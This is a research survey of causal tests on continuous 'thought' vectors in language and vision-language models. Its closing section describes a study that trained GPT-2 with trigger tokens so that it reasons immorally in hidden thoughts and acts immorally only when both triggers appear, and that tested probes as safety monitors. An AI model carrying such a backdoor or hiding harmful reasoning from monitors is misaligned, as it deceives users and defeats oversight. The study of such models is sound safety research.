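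Vectors of an unusual length cause a different problem. Each layer adds its output to a running vector. If that vector is a hundred times its normal length, the additions barely change it, so later layers all receive nearly the same vector.

Aswal and colleagues built a pause-token model on Llama that answered ProsQA equally well with or without its pause positions. When they amplified four random directions at those positions a hundredfold, 89.8% of its answers changed. The changes can't be due to lost reasoning, because the model didn't need anything stored there. The edit was large enough to disrupt the model anyway. A typical vector's component along four random directions out of 2,048 is only about 4% of the vector's length ($\sqrt{4/2048} \approx 0.044$), but amplifying it a hundredfold makes it more than four times as long as the original vector.

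Removing thoughts altogether avoids unfamiliar vectors but puts the end marker straight after the begin marker, six positions earlier than usual. The later stages of Coconut's curriculum contain no such input, so a model may fail on it simply for lack of training.

### A model that improved without its thoughts

The clearest reason to be wary of both arguments comes from the Coconut model trained with the disturbed curriculum, which mixed the training stages. On GSM8K with GPT-2, Aswal and colleagues found that removing this model's thoughts raised its accuracy from 30.8% to 39.1%. It lost 74 correct answers and gained 184, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

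The disturbed model evidently uses its thoughts when they are present, even though these scores show that it does better without them. When the researchers kept the thoughts but removed their sensitive part, accuracy fell to 9.9%, compared with 28.9% when they removed a random part of the same size. The thoughts also carried information about the problem. When the researchers restored them in a run on a partner problem, the output moved about 64% of the way back to the original, compared with 50% when they restored the question.

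The mixed training may have prepared the model to write out its reasoning when it has no continuous thoughts, though Aswal and colleagues didn't test this. If some of the extra updates came from the initial stage, the model would have practiced this kind of writing directly, but the description of the training doesn't include that detail.

Direct answering seems a less likely explanation, because Dilgren and Wiegreffe's GPT-2 models never scored above 27.8% when answering directly. An easy check would be to count the equations the model writes after the thoughts are removed.

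On Llama, removing the thoughts lowered the disturbed model's score by about two points, with 95 correct answers lost and 64 gained. Aswal and colleagues take the difference from GPT-2 as a sign that some model families need the thoughts more than others. But if the earlier interpretation is right, both models may be doing the same thing, and the results differ only because Llama reasons about as well with its thoughts as in writing. The Llama model may even write some steps after its thoughts, which would help explain why it scored so far above ordinary Coconut although its thoughts contained few readable intermediate results.

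An improvement after a model's thoughts are removed doesn't show that the model wasn't using them, because it may have switched to a different method. The fall to 9.9% also doesn't show that the thoughts contained good reasoning, since incomplete thoughts may have made the model do worse than it would have with none.

The version of this model trained on ProsQA has the opposite pattern. On GPT-2, removing its thoughts lowered accuracy from 96.0% to 91.8%, but removing only their sensitive part didn't lower it. Replacing each thought with its step average also did little harm. Differences between steps account for 99.1% of the variation in these thoughts, so thoughts at the same step are nearly identical for every problem and can carry little information about a particular one. The missing positions therefore seem a better explanation for the drop than Aswal and colleagues' suggestion that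 the useful signal is spread across the whole vector.

### Comparing different replacements

Trying several replacements is one way to guard against damage. In an appendix, Li and colleagues tried their six replacements on CODI with Llama, and the pattern across steps stayed much the same on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA.

The agreement among the six replacements doesn't rule out damage. If the model is especially fragile at one step, any strange input there will change more answers, so all six could produce similar results regardless of what the original thought contained. None of the six uses a real thought from another problem, and the appendix doesn't repeat the comparison for Coconut.

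Even an average isn't a normal thought. Its length follows from how much the thoughts differ:

$$\|\mu_t\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|h_t\|^2 - \mathbb{E}\|h_t - \mu_t\|^2$$

The more the thoughts at a step vary between problems, the shorter their average is compared with a typical thought. Adding noise causes the opposite problem by making thoughts longer. In a vector of $d$ numbers, noise of strength $\sigma$ has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, or roughly 45 for $\sigma = 1$ in Llama's 2,048 dimensions. Noise of that length could be mild or destructive, depending on how long the model's thoughts normally are.

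*Every Ablation Is a Dose* proposes treating each replacement as a dose and comparing it with the model's normal operating range. Replacing with zeros gives a different dose than replacing with averages, and the dose also varies between inputs. Reporting doses for continuous thoughts would show whether two replacements give different results because they remove different information or because one pushes the model further out of its normal range.

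A control should also change the thoughts by as much as the intervention it is compared with. Aswal and colleagues removed different components of the thoughts and, as a control, added random noise, which did no harm. But they matched the size of the noise to the component that thoughts at the same step share. For CODI on GPT-2, that component accounts for 5.6% of the variation on GSM8K, while the remainder specific to both problem and step accounts for about 48%. Removing the remainder therefore moves a thought about three times as far as the noise did ($\sqrt{48/5.6} \approx 2.9$). Removing the remainder did the most damage, but the control was too small to show how much of that damage came from the size of the change.

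### How changing part of a thought can mislead

Some experiments change a thought only along chosen directions. This can produce an effect that neither the original thought nor the donor thought could have had, even though it seems less disruptive than replacing the whole vector. Researchers call such an effect a subspace-patching illusion.

A small example shows how it arises. Let $u$ and $w$ be perpendicular unit vectors. Thoughts differ along $u$ from problem to problem, but no later part of the model reads $u$. A later part reads $w$ and can change the answer, but thoughts normally have no component along $w$, so this pathway is inactive. The original thought is $h = a\,u$ and the donor's is $h' = b\,u$. Swapping the whole thought changes only the component along $u$, so the answer stays the same.

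Now suppose that the experimenter swaps only the component along the diagonal direction $v = (u + w)/\sqrt{2}$. The new thought is

$$h + v v^{\top}(h' - h) = a\,u + \frac{b - a}{2}\,(u + w)$$

With $a = 2$ and $b = 6$, this gives $4u + 2w$. The patched thought has a component of 2 along $w$, where both real thoughts have 0, so it activates the idle pathway. The size of that component depends on the difference between the donor and the original. The answer may therefore change exactly as the donor's content predicts, even though the model never uses that content in a normal run.

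The sensitive directions of Aswal and colleagues are less vulnerable to this problem because they come from gradients, which have no component along a direction that nothing reads. But if every thought has the same small component $c$ along $w$, amplifying it tenfold gives $10c$, which may change the answer even though $c$ carries no information about the question. This could explain why amplification changed so many of Coconut's answers on ProsQA while removing all the thoughts changed almost none.

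When changing part of a thought has more effect than changing all of it, as in the edits by Chang and colleagues, the illusion may be responsible. It could also affect the feature edits in *Scratchpad Thinking*, because they change only part of a thought. Liang and Pan replaced whole vectors, as did Cywiński and colleagues, so the illusion can't explain their results.

### The controls in the main studies

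Four controls would deal with most of these problems. A random vector shows how much damage any change of the same size would do. A matched donor shares a chosen value or input with the original problem, so the experimenter can tell which difference matters. Using several interventions guards against the peculiarities of any one. Training the same model to answer without thoughts makes their absence familiar, although it may give the model a new way to reach the answer, as the disturbed curriculum seems to have done.

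Only Cywiński and colleagues used all four controls, with one model and 20 problem templates. A dash in the table means that a study's main interventions lacked that control.

| Study | Random vector | Matched donor | Several interventions | Trained to answer without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Latent Tokens Think?* | — | — | Targeted pushes, swaps | — |
| Cywiński and colleagues | Yes | Same intermediate values | Averages, random vectors | Yes, in the same model |
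| Liang and Pan | — | Same last input | Patching, swaps, blocked attention | Separate model only |
| Cui and colleagues | Noise, but as the intervention itself | — | Noise, fewer thoughts | — |
| Chang and colleagues | — | — | Removal, edits, swaps | — |
| Dilgren and Wiegreffe | — | — | Early stopping, step averages | Yes, in the same model |
| Li and colleagues | Noise, but as the intervention itself | — | Six replacements, compared on CODI with Llama | — |
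| Aswal and colleagues | Random directions, noise | — | Removal, patching, averages, amplification | Possibly, in the disturbed-curriculum model |

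## Whether thoughts hold several search paths at once

Hao and colleagues suggested that Coconut is highly accurate on ProsQA because a single thought can represent several paths through the graph at once. Their model with written reasoning often took a wrong branch early, then either invented a link or followed real links to a category that wasn't in the question. A vector doesn't have to specify one category, so a thought might represent several branches together, which a written step can't do.

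### Breadth-first search in a single vector

Breadth-first search explores a graph outwards from a starting point, following every branch by one link before going deeper. One version of Tom's problem has six nodes. Tom is a terpus and a zumpus. Every terpus is a brimpus, every brimpus is a lempus, and every scrompus is a zumpus. The question is whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. A model that begins by writing "Tom is a zumpus" has reached a dead end, because no link leads from zumpus to another node.

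Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, describe a thought that avoids this choice by mixing the embeddings of all the nodes reached so far:

$$h_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} u_v$$

Here $V_c$ is the set of nodes that the model can reach from Tom in at most $c$ links, $|V_c|$ is their number, and $u_v$ is the embedding of node $v$. Dividing by the square root keeps the vector at length 1. In Tom's problem, the mixture grows like this:

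| Thought | Nodes in the mixture | Weight of each | New nodes (the frontier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Tom | 1 | Tom |
| 1 | Tom, terpus, zumpus | 0.58 | terpus, zumpus |
| 2 | Tom, terpus, zumpus, brimpus | 0.50 | brimpus |
| 3 | Tom, terpus, zumpus, brimpus, lempus | 0.45 | lempus |

After the third thought, lempus has a weight of 0.45 and scrompus a weight of 0, so the model can answer by comparing the two weights. Zhu and colleagues call the mixture a superposition. In *Continuous Chain of Thought*, Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues give separate theoretical guarantees that continuous tokens can track several written traces in parallel.

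### A two-layer model that can do it

Zhu and colleagues prove that a transformer with only two layers can carry out this search. In their format, each link consists of three tokens, namely the source node, the target node and a marker that ends the link. Their construction extends the search by one link per thought:

1. In the first layer, two attention heads copy the source and the target into separate parts of the marker's vector. They find these tokens by their distance from the marker, so the same heads work for a graph of any length.
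2. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every marker whose source node is in the mixture, and adds the target node of that link.
3. A feed-forward layer removes any node whose weight is below a threshold and gives the remaining nodes equal weight.

At the first thought in Tom's problem, the two links from Tom and the link from terpus to brimpus match the mixture. The other two links don't, because neither brimpus nor scrompus is in the mixture yet, so the only new node is brimpus. The third step is needed because softmax attention always gives a little weight to links that don't match.

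The model needs about as many thoughts as the graph's diameter, the greatest distance between two connected nodes. The best known method for written reasoning in a fixed-depth transformer takes a number of steps proportional to the square of the number of nodes. An average ProsQA graph has 23 nodes, which gives a square of 529, while the longest solutions have six links. But nobody has proved that written reasoning needs that many steps, and Zhu and colleagues list such a proof as future work.

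The construction also assumes that all token embeddings are perpendicular, so the vectors must have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens. Nearly perpendicular embeddings could fit into fewer dimensions, but with some interference between them.

### What a small model learns

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training finds them. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained a two-layer GPT-2-style model from scratch on ProsQA problems with three or four links. Every node had its own token. At stage $i$, the model used $i$ thoughts and then had to predict the $i$-th node on the solution path.

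The model reached almost perfect accuracy. Two-layer models with written reasoning or no reasoning got about 75%, and a 12-layer model with written reasoning got 83%.

Zhu and colleagues then measured how much attention each thought paid to different links. These are the averages per link, added up over all attention heads in the second layer:

| Source of the link | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
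|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unreachable node | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Any reachable node | 2.12 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| A frontier node | 2.12 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| A frontier node, with the link on the solution path | 2.54 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 2.23 |

Attention at the first step is close to what the theory predicts. By the fourth step, links on the solution path get nearly four times as much attention as frontier links in general, and a typical reachable link gets little more than an unreachable one. The trained model seems to give more weight to promising branches rather than weighting all branches equally.

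That preference might come from training on the correct path. In a variant, Zhu and colleagues replaced the correct node at each stage with a random node from the frontier. The model still reached nearly perfect accuracy, and its thoughts had a similar structure. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025), a follow-up on the same task, analyses how training can produce such mixtures when the examples show only one path.

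All of this evidence is observational. The thoughts overlap with the right nodes, but Zhu and colleagues didn't change a thought to see whether the search changed with it. A pause-token model on GPT-2 reproduces the pattern, so it isn't specific to feeding hidden states back. Also on GPT-2, Aswal and colleagues found that most of the probability on candidate nodes was on those leading to the target, leaving little for the competing branches that a superposition should contain.

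### Reading, editing and replacing the mixture

Ecaterina Ștefănescu (2026), in *Read, Replace, Never Rewrite*, tested the theory causally in its own setting, a two-layer model trained from scratch on graph reachability. She fixed the criteria for her main tests before collecting the data. The study is public as a code repository, but its citation entry still has a placeholder where the paper's identifier should be, and there is no confirmed publication. The results are therefore best treated as provisional:

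| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Read the frontier from the thought | AUC of 0.9979 |
| Remove the thought | 42.9 points lost |
| Edit one branch before the final readout | No effect |
| Edit one branch at the final readout | Some effect |
| Insert a whole thought from a problem with a different structure | 91.7 points lost, as answers switch to the donor's |
| Insert a whole thought from a problem that differs only in which candidate is correct | No effect |

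AUC is the probability that a readout scores a randomly chosen frontier node above a randomly chosen other node. A useless readout would get 0.5, so an AUC of 0.9979 means the readout distinguishes frontier nodes from other nodes almost perfectly. The loss after removing the thought shows that the model depends on it, unlike fine-tuned GPT-2 on ProsQA.

The 91.7-point loss is more informative than the 42.9. With two possible answers, a broken model would still be right about half the time, so damage alone should lower a nearly perfect model's accuracy by about 50 points. A much larger loss means the model systematically gave the donor's answer, so the inserted thought must carry something that determines the answer.

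The branch edits are harder to reconcile with the theory. Ștefănescu tried several ways of isolating a branch, and also removed every direction from which a linear readout could recover it. These edits changed the answers only at the final readout. If each thought extended the mixture in the previous one, removing a branch early should often stop the model from reaching the target.

However, the theoretical model could repair some of these edits. Suppose an experimenter removes terpus from the model's first thought about Tom. Tom is still in the mixture, so the second thought picks up terpus again from the link "Tom is a terpus". The search reaches lempus one step late, which matters only if the model has no spare thoughts. A trained model could also recover the branch from the question or from earlier thoughts. So the lack of an effect doesn't rule out a search, but it does show that the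 answer doesn't depend on each readable branch in the simple way the formula suggests.

The last transplant in the table raises a more serious problem, because Ștefănescu found that it did not switch the model's answer. In Tom's problem, an experimenter could make the donor for this transplant by swapping the names "lempus" and "scrompus" throughout. The donor's third thought would then contain scrompus instead of lempus, and a model that compares these weights should switch its answer. Ștefănescu concludes that the thoughts carry the structure of the search, and that the model attaches the answer's identity late.

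One explanation is that a thought encodes a location in the question, such as the target of the third link, and the model reads the name from there. Exchanging the names would leave that location unchanged, so the donor's thought would lead to the right name in the original question. The repository lists both the branch edits and the name exchange as registered tests. The script for the other transplants has a filename beginning with "explore", so the 91.7-point result probably comes from an exploratory analysis and needs replication more than the registered tests do.

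### Adding a node to the mixture

An independent experimenter tried the opposite intervention on a model that Zhu and colleagues had trained. Instead of removing a branch, the experimenter added a node that the search couldn't have reached:

$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \alpha\, u_{\text{new}}$$

The factor $\alpha$ sets the strength of the addition relative to the length of the thought. The new node was three links before the wrong answer, so a model that treated it as part of the frontier should move towards that answer over the next three steps.

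The model's later thoughts did move in that direction. In the worked example, an addition as strong as the thought changed the search path but not the conclusion. Across many graphs, stronger additions made the wrong answer dominate on average, but even stronger ones weakened this effect. The results varied greatly between graphs of the same size.

This fits the idea that the model can process a thought as a sum of nodes, but it is weaker evidence that the thoughts the model computes are such sums. The experimenter made the addition at step 0, where the thought is just the embedding of the starting node in Zhu and colleagues' notation, so the addition may only have given the model a second starting node. Ștefănescu's edits, by contrast, changed what the model had computed.

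The experimenter also judged the outcome by how much the thoughts overlapped with each candidate, without checking the model's answer. The test graphs were synthetic and differed from those in training. On graphs with more branches, the model pointed to the wrong candidate even without the added node. Some node embeddings overlapped strongly, contrary to the proof's assumption, which may be why the added node sometimes appeared in the thoughts before the experimenter added it.

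### Thinking first and writing afterwards

Cui and colleagues looked for parallel search paths in arithmetic, using Coconut with GPT-2 on GSM8K, where the model depends more on its thoughts. They let the model take some steps as thoughts and then write out the rest. If a thought holds several solution paths, repeated continuations from it should differ.

When an ordinary Coconut model had fewer thoughts than usual, it often gave the final answer immediately instead of writing the remaining steps. Mixing earlier training stages into later ones, as Cui and colleagues also did on ProsQA, fixed this and raised accuracy when all steps were thoughts from 34.1% to 41.1%.

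For each problem, they sampled 100 continuations and counted the different next steps and final answers. For comparison, they used a model that wrote its first steps without random sampling and then sampled the rest. The averages were:

| Steps before sampling | Next steps, after thoughts | Next steps, after writing | Answers, after thoughts | Answers, after writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.8 | 3.7 | 28.4 | 9.3 |
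| 2 | 20.4 | 3.3 | 25.5 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 20.0 | 2.7 | 21.8 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 17.2 | 2.0 | 17.7 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 15.8 | 1.3 | 15.8 | 1.4 |

Continuations after thoughts were far more varied, but they became less varied when the model took more steps as thoughts. Cui and colleagues expected a true breadth-first search to accumulate possibilities instead, so they conclude that the model drops some paths.

The counts don't establish that conclusion, though it may be right. As a breadth-first search proceeds, the set of visited nodes grows, but the number of options for the next step may not. In Tom's problem, the mixture grows from three nodes to five while the frontier shrinks from two nodes to one. Arithmetic solutions also have fewer steps left as the model proceeds, so their continuations can differ less.

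Variety also doesn't prove that the thought held several worked-out solutions. A written step fixes a particular number, whereas a vague thought could leave the model unsure what to write and so produce many different guesses. After one thought, at least one of the 100 answers was right for 82.3% of problems, compared with 62.2% after one written step. But the model couldn't reliably pick out the right answer, since its most common answer was right for only 44.2% of problems, almost the same as the 44.1% after a written step. After five steps, the most common answer was right less often with thoughts (39.4%) than with written steps (43.6%).

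Aswal and colleagues also looked for superposition in arithmetic by decoding each thought. They seldom found two different intermediate results in the same step in any of their models. This method would miss a result that doesn't appear among the decoded tokens, but the finding doesn't support the idea that the varied continuations come from several calculations done in parallel.

Cui and colleagues' claim that stronger supervision narrows the range of possibilities holds only for GPT-2. When they sampled final answers after all the thoughts, the strongly supervised CoLaR gave an average of 3.2 different answers on GPT-2, while CODI gave 13.0. On Llama, CoLaR gave 7.6 and CODI gave 6.4.

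### When mixtures survive training

*The Illusion of Superposition?*, by Michael Rizvi-Martel, Guillaume Rabusseau and Marius Mosbach, compares ordinary pretrained models given mixtures as input, pretrained models fine-tuned with Coconut, and small models trained from scratch. Only the models trained from scratch showed signs of superposition.

For the ordinary models, they used Soft Thinking, a method that feeds back an average of token embeddings, weighted by the model's own probabilities. In QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, replacing this average with the single most likely token hardly changed the hidden states. The average cosine similarity between the hidden states with and without the replacement was 0.996, where 1 means the same direction. But the replacement removed little, because one token already dominated the averages. Their entropy was 0.18, roughly that of two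 tokens weighted 96 to 4.

The researchers therefore also mixed tokens with equal weights. In Pythia-1B, a smaller language model, the final layers still concentrated the probability on a few tokens. A copy with random parameters didn't do this, and the effect grew gradually during pretraining. They infer that learning to predict the next token makes a model settle on one. This matters for Coconut because it feeds back a vector from the last layer. Still, a vector that strongly favours one token can also hold information that a token readout misses.

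In GPT-2 fine-tuned on ProsQA, the final answer dominated the readout at every step. In Tom's problem, the readout would be lempus at every thought, without terpus or brimpus first. Models that wrote out their reasoning instead favoured the correct next node until the last step. In small models trained from scratch, the thoughts favoured the correct next node but gave its wrong neighbours considerable probability too, as a search with several open branches would.

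Removing the thoughts also had very different effects. The fine-tuned models lost at most one point, while a two-layer model trained from scratch fell from 94.5% to 13.8%. Part of this contrast may come from the scoring. The researchers scored the fine-tuned models by comparing the probabilities of the two candidates, so those models had to choose one of them. The small model scored far below guessing, which suggests that it often named neither candidate. But scoring can't explain why GPT-2 doesn't need its thoughts, because Aswal and colleagues found the same with scoring that evidently allowed any answer. Under that scoring, GPT-2 without any training on the task got only 2.4%.

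### Whether a deeper model solves the graph while reading

GPT-2 has 12 layers, while the model in the theory has two. Perhaps the extra layers let GPT-2 find the answer while it processes the question, before its first continuous thought.

In principle, a deeper model could do this. Zhu and colleagues cite a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that a transformer can decide reachability without written steps if its depth grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. This slow growth is enough because the model can join paths it has already found, making paths of two links, then four, then eight. Three rounds would therefore cover the six links of the longest ProsQA solutions.

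The readouts from fine-tuned GPT-2 suggest that the answer is available early. On ProntoQA, the correct label's share of the probability was about 93% before the thoughts began, fell to about 60% during them, and recovered afterwards. Cui and colleagues also examined which ten tokens received the most attention for each part of the answer. In one ProsQA example, all ten were in the question after they excluded one token. In a GSM8K example, most were thoughts.

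To find out whether depth is responsible, Rizvi-Martel and his co-authors trained models of different depths from scratch, all 768 dimensions wide. They report one run in the main text and the averages of three in an appendix. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Layers | One run, with thoughts | One run, without | Three runs, with thoughts | Three runs, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.5 | 13.8 | 96.0 | 30.9 |
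| 4 | 96.2 | 16.0 | 96.9 | 33.2 |
| 8 | 95.2 | 53.0 | 83.4 | 67.9 |
| 12 | 91.2 | 34.1 | 71.7 | 54.4 |

The paper's main text and appendix draw opposite conclusions from these results. The main text says that greater depth doesn't lead to shortcuts, because the 12-layer model still lost 57 points without its thoughts. The appendix says that deeper models can extract the answer without thoughts, because the average drop shrank from 65 points at two layers to 17 at twelve. The appendix's average over three runs is the better evidence, but the runs varied widely at 12 layers, where the drop had a standard deviation of 27 points.

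Even the averages don't show that deeper models solved the graph. The gap narrowed partly because accuracy with thoughts fell. Accuracy without thoughts rose, but it would also rise to 50% if a model learned only to name one of the two candidates. The 8-layer average of 67.9% is higher than that, but below the roughly 75% that Zhu and colleagues' two-layer model reached when trained to answer directly. None of these models comes close to the roughly 98% that fine-tuned GPT-2 gets without its thoughts.

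Width also affects how much a model relies on its thoughts. Two-layer models with 128 dimensions or fewer scored at most 67.1% with thoughts and lost no more than 6.5 points without them. At 256 dimensions, the loss was 48 points. When the researchers added layers while keeping the number of parameters the same, the loss nearly vanished at 12 layers, but those models were also narrower, at 320 dimensions, so the comparison can't separate the effects of depth and width.

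Depth and pretraining, even together, don't explain the difference between GPT-2 and the small models, because GPT-2 does well on ProsQA without thoughts only if its training also includes worked solutions. The usual curriculum for the models trained from scratch never includes a complete written solution. A fairer test of depth would give two-layer and 12-layer models the same pretraining and worked solutions, then remove their thoughts.

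GPT-2 also probably doesn't solve the graph by following its links. A model that joined paths while reading should have switched to the new correct answer when Jin and colleagues edited the links, but their Coconut model seldom did. GPT-2 probably settles on an answer before its first thought, but it seems to rely at least partly on cues that usually accompany the right answer. Testing the small models with the same edits would show whether the ones that need their thoughts follow the links.

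## Whether the findings extend to image reasoning and misaligned reasoning

Most causal tests of continuous thoughts used small text models that solve arithmetic problems or follow links in a graph. Researchers have since run similar tests on models that reason about images, and one study looked for harmful intentions in a text model's continuous thoughts.

### Perturbing thoughts about images

A vision-language model turns an image into vectors and processes them together with the words of a question. Some of these models also compute continuous thoughts before answering. Training usually pushes the thoughts to resemble the features of a helpful second image, such as an enlarged view of the object that the question is about.

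Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, tested three such models, Monet, LVR and Mirage, with causal mediation analysis. This method asks how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. Here the cause is the input $X$ (image and question), the mediator is the thoughts $Z$, and the outcome is the answer $Y$. If all the effects are linear,

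$$\text{total effect of } X \text{ on } Y = c + ab$$

where $a$ is the effect of $X$ on $Z$, $b$ the effect of $Z$ on $Y$, and $c$ the effect of $X$ on $Y$ by the direct route. If either $a$ or $b$ is zero, nothing passes through the thoughts. Li, Chen and colleagues tested the two links separately and didn't estimate the direct effect.

To test the first link, the researchers changed the whole input. They used 100 questions from five test sets for Monet and LVR, and a set of planning problems for Mirage. Thoughts at the same position pointed in nearly the same direction whatever the question, and they became more alike as the reasoning continued. Within a single problem, LVR's thoughts were nearly identical to each other by the second step, and Monet's by the fifth. The researchers conclude that the thoughts hardly depend on the input.

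Similarity alone is weak evidence for that. Suppose all thoughts share a component of length 1, and each also has its own component of length 0.25, perpendicular to all the others. Any two thoughts then have a cosine similarity of $1/(1 + 0.25^2) \approx 0.94$, but the small components could still identify every question.

The test of the second link is more convincing. The researchers replaced all of Monet's thoughts, at every position and for every question, with one fixed vector. The accuracies, in percent, were:

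| Test set | Own thoughts | Fixed vector |
|---|---|---|
| V* (small details in large photos) | 82.7 | 83.3 |
| HR-Bench-4K (high-resolution images) | 71.1 | 70.1 |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite (real-world scenes) | 46.9 | 46.2 |

The gain on V* is only one question out of 191. The fixed vector can't contain anything about a particular image, so Monet's accuracy evidently doesn't depend on what its thoughts contain. The results include accuracy but not flip rates, so some answers may still have changed.

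Mirage, which plans routes around obstacles, gave similar results. Replacing its thoughts with noise of the same average and spread changed its accuracy by less than a percentage point. Using near-zero vectors instead lowered one version's score from 77.0% to 35.5%, but that version had started repeating itself, so the drop reflects disrupted generation rather than lost information.

### Describing the image in words

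As an alternative, Li, Chen and colleagues trained a model called CapImagine to describe the intermediate images in words. They replaced each intermediate image in Monet's training data with a description and kept 17,000 good examples out of 125,000. CapImagine scored 85.9% on V*, compared with 83.3% for the published Monet. On MME-RealWorld-Lite, CapImagine scored 54.8% and Monet scored 46.9%.

The data filtering may explain part of this lead, so they also trained Monet on the same 17,000 examples. In a third version, a single placeholder token replaced each description:

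| Trained on the same examples | V* | HR-Bench-4K | HR-Bench-8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous thoughts (Monet) | 79.6 | 70.7 | 67.9 |
| Placeholder token | 82.7 | 74.1 | 69.8 |
| Written descriptions (CapImagine) | 85.9 | 74.1 | 70.7 |

The placeholder beat the continuous thoughts on all three tests. The descriptions added about three points (six questions) on V* and little or nothing on the other two. On MME-RealWorld-Lite, the placeholder version reached 53.5%, so most of CapImagine's advantage there seems to come from cleaner data. These results are stronger evidence against Monet's continuous thoughts than for written descriptions.

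CapImagine depends on its written reasoning. When another model rewrote that reasoning to support a wrong answer, accuracy on V* fell to 22.5%. Li, Chen and colleagues contrast this with Monet's stable score, but the rewritten text actively misled CapImagine, while the fixed vector used on Monet only removed information. Replacing CapImagine's reasoning with irrelevant descriptions would have been a fairer test.

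### Why the models ignore their thoughts

Viveiros and colleagues agree that current models make little use of these thoughts. They tested Monet, LVR and two other methods, ILVR and LanteRn, in models of three and seven billion parameters. They replaced the thoughts with zeros, noise or features of an unrelated image, or skipped them. In all 18 combinations of model and test set, at least one replacement did not make the model significantly worse.

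One version of Monet shows why they tried several replacements. On GQA, another test set, replacing its thoughts with zeros lowered its accuracy from 70.2% to 33.8%, but replacing them with features of an unrelated image left it at 69.8%. Someone who had tried only zeros would have concluded that the thoughts were necessary.

To find the cause, Viveiros and colleagues gave the models ideal thoughts, computed directly from the helpful image, but accuracy still hardly improved. A LanteRn model with ideal thoughts scored 79%, the same as a model trained with pause tokens. In most training data, the helpful image is part of the original, so everything in it is already in the model's input.

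They therefore trained LanteRn on two tasks in which the thoughts supplied new information. In the first, they masked the relevant part of the original image. The model scored 75% with ideal thoughts and about 60% with uninformative ones. In the second, the model chose the correct rotation of a Tetris-like shape from four options, and the helpful image showed the rotated shape. The model scored 86% with ideal thoughts and between 25% and 30% with uninformative ones, compared with 25% for guessing.

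So these models can learn to depend on thoughts that contain information they can't easily get elsewhere. But on the rotation task, the model scored only 33% with thoughts it had generated itself, because it had learned to use good thoughts but not to produce them.

### Changing the markers or removing the other routes

The markers around the thoughts might matter even if the contents don't. *Beyond Visual Memory* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the two separately in six model versions. Replacing the contents with zeros, random vectors or fixed vectors changed average accuracy by at most 2.7 points. When given thoughts from another example, the model chose that example's answer in only 5.3% to 12.7% of cases, below the 25% expected from a random choice among four options.

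The researchers also looked at questions that a model answered correctly only with thoughts. In most versions of two of the methods, the model still solved 78% to 100% of these questions when it had the markers with nothing between them. Zeroing the markers lowered accuracy by about 60 points in two of the six versions, which then kept starting new blocks of thoughts without finishing. In these versions, the markers seem to act as learned instructions that change how the model processes the image.

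Park, Jung and Kang (2026), in *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary*, built a model designed to depend on its hidden reasoning. It repeatedly updates the hidden states of the question while rereading the image, then discards everything else that contains image information before it answers. This loop differs from Coconut's, but it lets an experimenter test a hidden state that is the model's only source of image information. On V*, replacing the final state with one from another example lowered accuracy from 81.2% to 14.0%.

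They also used pairs of similar images for which the same question has opposite answers. Swapping the final states within each pair lowered accuracy from 73.3% to 26.7%. These figures add up to 100%, as they would if the model always answered for the image the state came from. This is strong evidence that the answer follows the content of the state, though the design guarantees that the answer depends on the state to some extent.

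It is less clear how much the repeated updates contribute. The model already scored 75.4% on V* using the state before any updates. But the share of image pairs for which the model answered both questions correctly rose from 22.7% to 52.7% with the updates.

### Training a model with a hidden trigger

The thoughts in these experiments concern details of images rather than intentions. In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) asked whether a model could reason immorally in its continuous thoughts while describing moral actions, and whether anyone could detect the immoral reasoning.

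Ramjee trained GPT-2 with Coconut's curriculum on 10,000 social situations, each with a moral and an immoral line of reasoning. In one, Jack has borrowed $10,000 from a friend. The moral reasoning leads him to repay the money, and the immoral reasoning leads him to claim that he gave it to charity.

Two trigger tokens at the start of the prompt determined which reasoning and which action the model trained on. The trigger T brought in immoral reasoning, and the trigger O allowed an immoral action, but only together with T. GPT-4o then classified the model's actions on 1,000 new situations:

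| Triggers in the prompt | Reasoning in training | Action in training | Moral actions in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Moral | Moral | 94.2% |
| T | Immoral | Moral | 91.7% |
| O | Moral | Moral | 93.8% |
| T and O | Immoral | Immoral | 12.4% |

Ramjee calls the model "armed" when it has T in its prompt, because adding O would then produce immoral actions. To detect this state, he trained a probe for each of six thoughts. The probes learned to distinguish runs with T and O from runs with O alone. He then tested whether they could distinguish runs with T from runs with no trigger, where the model's actions were almost equally moral:

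| Thought | Accuracy of the probe | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| First | 89.4% | 0.951 |
| Second | 84.7% | 0.922 |
| Third | 78.3% | 0.874 |
| Fourth | 71.2% | 0.803 |
| Fifth | 64.8% | 0.724 |
| Sixth | 58.3% | 0.651 |

The armed state was easy to detect in the first thought and much harder in the last. Ramjee interprets this as the model forming a plan early and then suppressing it, and recommends that safety monitors focus on the early thoughts.

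### Whether the thoughts caused the immoral actions

The probes may have detected the trigger T itself. In both the training comparison and the test, T is present in only one of the two groups. The first thought comes soon after the prompt, so it may contain a trace of T that fades over later steps. To check this, an experimenter could train a model with a trigger that has no moral significance and see whether a probe detects it equally well.

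Ramjee also argues that the immoral actions come from the thoughts and not directly from the triggers, because O alone has no such effect. This doesn't follow, because T and O both stay in the prompt and the model can attend to them when it writes the action. It could learn the rule "immoral if both are present" without using its thoughts.

The closest test to an intervention varied the number of thoughts. With both triggers in the prompt, the share of moral actions was 43.7% after two thoughts, 12.4% after six and 18.3% after ten. The number of thoughts affects behaviour, but changing it alters the amount of computation as well as the content. There is no result for zero thoughts, which would show how much of the behaviour the prompt can produce directly.

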